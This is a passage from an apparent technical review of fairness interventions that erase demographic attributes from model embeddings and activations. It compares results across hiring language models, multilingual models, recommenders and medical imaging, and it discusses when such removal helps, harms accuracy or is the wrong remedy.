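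On more realistic tasks, this advantage disappeared. Ahsan and Wallace gave Gemma-2 models real patient notes that differed only in the stated race and asked about the risk of a condition. They also used invented cases about pain medication. Switching off all the race features they could find had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Telling the models to ignore race reduced the gap in four. They suggest that when notes are complex, the models spread race over more features and mix it with medical information. Tripathy and Buckmann found no features tied to race in Gemma-3, although the average difference between the groups was easy to measure. Averages may work better because they add up small contributions from many features.

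An earlier method, SHIFT (2024), succeeded on a simpler test by removing gender features from a classifier trained on biased biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test is too easy to validate the method, because features tied to particular words are enough to pass it. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) extends feature editing to models that handle images and trains the autoencoder without attribute labels.

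### One edit for several languages

A multilingual model may represent gender differently in each language, so an edit fitted on English may not remove it in Dutch. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to give the languages a common representation before applying the edit. They trained an autoencoder on about 153,000 sentences from TED talks in English, French, German and Dutch. One encoder, shared by all four languages, compresses a sentence's embedding to 128 numbers. A separate decoder for each language then rebuilds the embedding of that sentence or its translation. Sentences with the same meaning therefore end up close together. Peng and colleagues apply INLP or SentDebias to the 128 numbers, then decode the result so that the model can continue processing it.

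The test gives Aya Expanse 8B pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is how far the model's rate of choosing the more stereotypical sentence is from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over gender, race and religion. All the edits in this table were fitted on English data.

| Test language | Unedited | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | SentDebias, original space | SentDebias, shared space |
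|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

The English edits barely helped the other languages in the original space, but in the shared space they reduced the scores by 38 to 64 percent. Each test set has only 40 pairs, though. On so few pairs, a model that chose at random would differ from 50 percent by about 6 points on average, so some of the edited scores are already near chance.

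The bias scores may have fallen because of the debiasing or because the model was damaged. Compression to 128 numbers discards information, and a damaged model would choose between the sentences more randomly. Scores for embeddings that pass through the autoencoder without debiasing would distinguish the two explanations, but Peng and colleagues don't show them. They report changes of at most 1.3 percent on three standard language tests, which is evidence against severe damage.

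### Recommendations from a language model

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, edit a version of Llama 3.2 1B that recommends films or insurance products. Its prompt names a user, sometimes lists what the user has already watched, and asks for one of 100 candidates. The edit has two parts:

- A projection removes the sensitive attribute from the vector that summarises the prompt. To catch non-linear information, the method adds 4,096 wave-shaped functions of the vector as extra coordinates and runs INLP on the longer vector. It then keeps only the block of the projection matrix that acts on the original coordinates.
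- Small trainable modules, called adapters, restore accuracy. One gate decides how strongly to apply the projection for each attribute, and another decides how much of a learned correction to add back.

The table shows results for removing three attributes together: gender, age and occupation for the films, and marital status, age and occupation for the insurance products. Leakage is how far a small neural probe's AUROC is from 50 percent, averaged over the attributes.

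| Task | Right item ranked first: before | After | Leakage: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, with viewing history | 58.0% | 56.1% | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| Films, without history | 45.2% | 43.2% | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Insurance | 57.7% | 57.4% | 5.5 | 0.1 |

Accuracy hardly fell, but the explanation for the low leakage is doubtful. In the four-point example, deleting the added product left z₁ and z₂ unchanged. Similarly, keeping only the block for the original coordinates makes the edit linear again, so the extra coordinates can't provide the non-linear removal they were meant for. The low leakage must come from the linear part of the edit, the training of the adapters, or a probe that missed some remaining sensitive information.

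Cui and colleagues define fairness as giving a person the same recommendations whatever their group, but they measure leakage instead. Their experiment therefore shows representational fairness at best. On insurance, the competing method UP5 ranked the right product first 82 percent of the time, with leakage of only 0.7, so the claim of state-of-the-art accuracy doesn't hold there.

### Evidence on newer models

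Studies of newer models mostly measure decisions without editing the models. Among thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gender gaps of about 0.1 points or less, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. But Karvonen and Marks found that including Meta's company description in the prompt induced gender bias in the commercial models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a small gap under one prompt doesn't show that a model is unbiased under others. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) changed hiring rates by shifting activations along a direction for expertise, but found no significant differences between demographic groups.

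The largest study supports Karvonen and Marks on which groups the bias favors. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In ten before-and-after pairs of models, this training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. Karvonen and Marks did not fit a direction for disability.

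Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tripathy and Buckmann repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit, although both examined activations. The newest models that Karvonen and Marks edited, Gemma-3 and Mistral Small, date from early 2025. Every model edited in these experiments has public weights except Claude 3 Sonnet, which its own developer edited. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes methods that edit activations as less widely adopted than other remedies for bias.

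## When is removing demographic information the wrong remedy?

Removing demographic information from an embedding makes predictions fairer only if the head uses that information when it shouldn't. In medicine, using it may be right, because a patient's sex or age can affect both how likely a disease is and how it looks in a scan. Critics also object that edits can create equality by making predictions worse for everyone, that no single edit suits every use, and that the labels needed to make the edits are often missing.

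### Encoding race without using it

A probe can predict race from the embeddings of a network that never learned anything about race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and fitted a new last layer, the probe, to predict whether a patient was White, Asian or Black. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80 across the three groups. It was 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with one that had random weights. The probe's success therefore reflects information in the X-rays and is no evidence that the disease detector uses race.

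The detector's error rates did differ between groups. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, it wrongly reported no abnormality in 23 percent of the Black patients and 20 percent of the White patients who had one. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, both figures were 20 percent. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the detector found 71 percent of cases in Black patients and 77 percent in White patients, and the gap was still six points after resampling. The researchers found no strong evidence that the detector used race, though statistical tests linked race to its output for effusion.

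Removing race directly also changed little. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used linear regression to subtract one attribute at a time from the embeddings of six frozen encoders, then retrained linear heads for ten findings. Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the heads' AUROC by less than 0.001 on average. Probes predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the heads' AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, yet removing it lowered the heads' AUROC by 0.018. About half of the variation in these reductions depended on how strongly the attribute and the finding were associated among the patients.

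Kim and colleagues also measured the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Also removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation raised it to 0.079. Some of this gap is noise, because the best and worst of four groups will differ somewhat even if a model is equally accurate for all of them. The removal was also only linear, and a neural probe still recovered race with an AUROC of 0.91. But a hospital using a linear head on these embeddings would hardly have narrowed the gap by removing race.

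Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, got results that seem to conflict with this. They trained whole networks on MIMIC-CXR, the same set of Boston X-rays that Kim and colleagues used. The more a network's embeddings revealed about patients' demographic groups, the more its error rates differed between those groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy patients and 0.71 for race in detecting effusion.

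The set-ups explain at least part of the difference. A network trained for a single diagnosis can reshape its embeddings to use age or race, which a frozen encoder can't do. A correlation across networks doesn't prove that the encoded information causes the gaps, either. Yang and colleagues have better evidence from using adversarial training to remove the information, which closed a 20-point gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, at a similar AUROC. However, giving more weight to the worst-off group during training also closed the gap, so removing the information wasn't necessary. The fairer networks also tended to be less evenly calibrated, meaning the accuracy of their stated probabilities differed more between groups.

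### Does removing age also remove signs of disease?

Erasing age and sex from frozen embeddings lowered the AUROC for disease in all twelve combinations of encoder and disease that Sharma (2026) tested in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, by 0.008 to 0.090. There are two possible explanations. The head may have used age as a clue because older people in the data had glaucoma more often. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing age also erases signs of glaucoma. Sharma's test distinguishes them:

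1. Pair each patient who has the disease with a patient of the same sex and nearly the same age who doesn't. Age and sex then no longer predict the diagnosis.
2. Retrain the head on these pairs, erase age and sex, retrain it again, and measure the loss of accuracy.
3. Subtract the average loss from repeating the erasure with age and sex labels shuffled between patients.

Any remaining loss should come from signs of disease. It never exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect. One dataset supplied only 79 pairs, which Sharma could match on age but not on sex.

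Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and matching removes true associations as well as accidental ones, so Sharma somewhat overstates the case by describing all twelve losses as demographic shortcuts. The test shows that the edits left the signs of disease largely intact. A hospital that wants to use age could erase it from the embedding and give it to the head as a separate input, so that a doctor can see how much weight it receives. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that if an attribute directly causes a disease, as sex does for breast cancer, a model should rely on it as much as its causal effect warrants.

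If a disease is more common in one group, full removal also causes the base-rate problems described earlier. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this on seven tasks after deleting half of the positive cases from one group. Removing the attribute overall widened the equalized odds gap in four tasks, in one of them from 0.05 to 0.31. Removing it within each task label narrowed the gap in six and lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03. On the two chest X-ray tasks, though, overall removal roughly halved the gap.

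### Editing the X-ray instead of the embedding

Removal is most likely to help when the link between the attribute and the disease is an accident of the training data. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2024) created such a case from CheXpert in *Universal Debiased Editing on Foundation Models for Fair Medical Image Classification*. Their training data included 5,000 women and 500 men with effusion, and 500 women and 5,000 men without it. The test data were balanced.

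Their method, UDE, learns a single noise pattern ε and adds it to every X-ray, so the embedding becomes f(x + ε). Training raises the loss of a fixed sex classifier while keeping ε small. A second version tries small random changes to ε and keeps the best. It doesn't need the encoder's gradients, so it suits a customer who can only send images to a supplier. The table shows accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points. Only UDE edits the images.

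| Method | Effusion: gap | Accuracy | Pneumonia: gap | Accuracy | Edema: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.0 | 72.9% | 70.0 | 59.6% | 39.0 | 74.5% |
| More weight on the worst-off group | 58.0 | 72.3% | 56.0 | 61.0% | 40.5 | 74.8% |
| Balanced batches | 50.5 | 74.3% | 72.0 | 60.5% | 43.0 | 76.0% |
| UDE | 23.0 | 75.1% | 25.0 | 61.3% | 17.0 | 75.6% |
| UDE without gradients | 25.0 | 72.8% | 27.0 | 61.5% | 15.5 | 75.1% |

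UDE cut the gaps by more than half without losing accuracy. This result is good evidence that UDE works against a false clue, but it doesn't show what happens when a disease truly differs by sex.

It is also unclear how much information about sex UDE removes. If the encoder were linear, adding ε would shift every embedding by the same amount and leave the difference between men's and women's embeddings unchanged. A newly trained classifier could then still predict sex, even though the fixed one would fail. The encoder is non-linear, and the smaller gaps show that ε does more than shift the embeddings. But Jin, Deng and colleagues don't report how accurately a new classifier can predict sex from the altered embeddings.

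### Equality by doing worse for everyone

In the first section's example, the hospital recommended 48 of 60 qualified men and 24 of 40 qualified women. A head that recommends 42 of these men and 28 of these women has a true positive rate of 0.70 in both groups. One that recommends 33 and 22 has a rate of 0.55 in both. Both heads remove the gap, but the second recommends fewer qualified women than the hospital did.

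In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) looked for this problem in occupation prediction on the Bias in Bios dataset. They propose that a remedy should narrow the gap between groups without worsening results for the group that was worse off. The table reports the gap as a root mean square over professions, in percentage points.

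| Remedy | Gap | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% | 79.89% |
| Hardt and colleagues' equality of opportunity | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% | 72.81% |
| A separate head for each gender | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% | 79.87% |
| Adding gender-swapped biographies | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% | 79.79% |
| INLP | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% | 78.14% |

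Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remedies either hardly narrow the gap or harm both groups. This describes INLP well, which lowered each gender's rate by nearly two points, and Hardt and colleagues' method, which lowered each by about seven. It describes gender-swapped biographies less well, since they narrowed the gap by a tenth and lowered the two rates by only 0.02 and 0.19 points.

The averages also hide differences between professions. INLP lowered the true positive rate of the worse-off gender in about half of them. It widened the gap between genders in 14 percent of professions, and each of the other methods widened it in 39 percent. A supplier should therefore publish each group's rates as well as the gap.

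The harm from lowering both groups' rates depends on the use. If the hospital has a fixed number of interview places, a place that one applicant loses goes to another, so the hospital selects less well but interviews the same number of people. In diagnosis, a patient whose illness the model misses may lose out without anyone else gaining.

### Can one edit suit every context?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair in every context. A lender should perhaps ignore gender, but someone who wants help with an email about a conflict at work may need the model to understand the conflict's gender dynamics. Knowing that a patient is pregnant may be essential to a medical decision. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some context would, they argue, leave too little information for any task. The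 number of combinations of attributes also grows very quickly as attributes are added. They acknowledge that their argument isn't mathematical.

A linear edit that makes the average embeddings of k groups equal needs to delete at most k − 1 directions. Handling ten yes-or-no attributes one at a time therefore takes at most ten of an embedding's 768 directions. But the ten attributes form 1,024 combinations, and equalising the averages of all of them could take every direction. A supplier can therefore remove many attributes separately but may not be able to protect every combination of them. Deleting even ten directions can remove a lot of information that a customer needs. In CLIP, deleting ten directions for age also removed most of the information about race.

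The argument is much weaker against edits fitted to a single task. A supplier can keep the original embeddings and give each customer a different edit. For a two-valued attribute and 768-number embeddings, a LEACE edit can be stored as about 1,500 numbers, so even thousands of edits would take up little space. Anthis and colleagues say that current methods such as fine-tuning can't change a language model's associations for only one task. But a supplier could apply an edit to the activations, such as Karvonen and Marks's, for hiring decisions and leave it off for emails. Someone would still have to identify the context of each request, and a chatbot may receive a résumé and a medical question in the same conversation.

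Even an edit fitted to one task may not keep a network fair in a different population. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston-trained networks on five other X-ray datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute they examined, one had a correlation of 0.98 between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere, but five had a negative correlation, so the fairest network in Boston was often a poor choice for other hospitals.

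Across 42 tests on the other datasets, choosing the network whose embeddings revealed the least about demographic groups led to smaller gaps than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal led to the smallest average gap outside Boston. This is a strong argument for removal when a supplier can't test a model everywhere it will be used. But the reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty. The test used can't give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ when comparing two sets of 42 results, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated resamples of the same results as new data.

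### Working without sensitive labels

Many datasets lack the sensitive labels that most edits need. Only two of the six X-ray datasets in Yang and colleagues' study record race, and neither of Sharma's two retinal datasets records ethnicity.

UDE and LEACE don't need attribute labels and task labels for the same people. UDE, for example, can use one set of patients to learn its noise pattern and another to train the disease classifier. TC-LEACE needs both labels for each patient, so although it is the linear edit best suited to equalized odds, it is also the hardest one to fit when labels are missing.

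A supplier can also guess the demographic labels. Leteno and colleagues' sex predictor worked almost as well when they trained it on another dataset, and Representation Neutralization can infer groups from a deliberately biased network's confidence in its predictions.

LEACE tolerates wrong guesses well if the mistakes are random. Let a be the true attribute, coded 0 or 1, and let a′ be a guess that is wrong with probability r, whatever the person's embedding. Then

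Cov(z, a′) = (1 − 2r)·Cov(z, a).

Random errors in the demographic labels shrink the covariance between labels and embeddings but don't change its direction, which is all that LEACE uses. With enough data, labels that are wrong 30 percent of the time would give the same edit as correct ones. Errors that depend on the embedding are more dangerous. If whoever supplies the labels guesses that every experienced nurse is a woman, LEACE will remove nursing experience and may leave much of the information about sex.

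Guessed labels are less reliable for checking the result. If the two groups are equally large and a fraction r of the labels are wrong at random, the measured demographic parity gap is 1 − 2r times the true gap. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.10. A supplier with only a few accurate labels, perhaps from volunteers, should probably save them for testing.

### Balanced data, separate thresholds or a new head

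Balancing the training data is a sensible first choice when the attribute is relevant to the task and there are enough examples of every combination of group and label. It breaks an accidental association between group and label without removing information from the embeddings, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment with resampled tweets. But balanced batches helped little on the skewed X-rays, where the pneumonia data included only 150 men with the disease. Jin, Deng and colleagues attribute this to the frozen encoder, which stays the same when the head is trained on balanced data.

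Separate thresholds are preferable when a model ranks patients equally well in each group but gives one group higher scores. On the Boston X-rays, Glocker and colleagues' model cleared 80 percent of healthy Black patients and 75 percent of healthy White ones. It also wrongly cleared 25 percent of Black patients with an abnormality and 19 percent of White ones. The AUROC was 0.85 for both groups, so a stricter threshold for clearing Black patients could bring both rates close to those for White patients.

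Setting a separate threshold for each group can't fix a model that ranks one group's patients less accurately. On the resampled Stanford data, the AUROC for effusion, which measures this ranking, was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. A hospital also needs to know each patient's group and have plenty of data to set separate thresholds for every task, as Jin, Deng and colleagues note. Parikh and colleagues still recommend separate thresholds if the aim is only to equalise error rates and nobody needs the embeddings to be free of the attribute.

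Retraining the head is better when a customer has trustworthy labels from its own population and the encoder captures the relevant differences in every group. Retraining takes little compute and can include a fairness penalty, as in Representation Neutralization, but it helps only that customer. Removing the attribute from the embeddings makes more sense for a supplier that can't control how its customers train their heads, as long as no customer needs the attribute.

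Retraining part of the encoder as well can make a model's scores correlate more strongly with age. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of 24 layers in an eye encoder on a small dataset in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. The AUROC for glaucoma hardly changed, but among healthy eyes the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.
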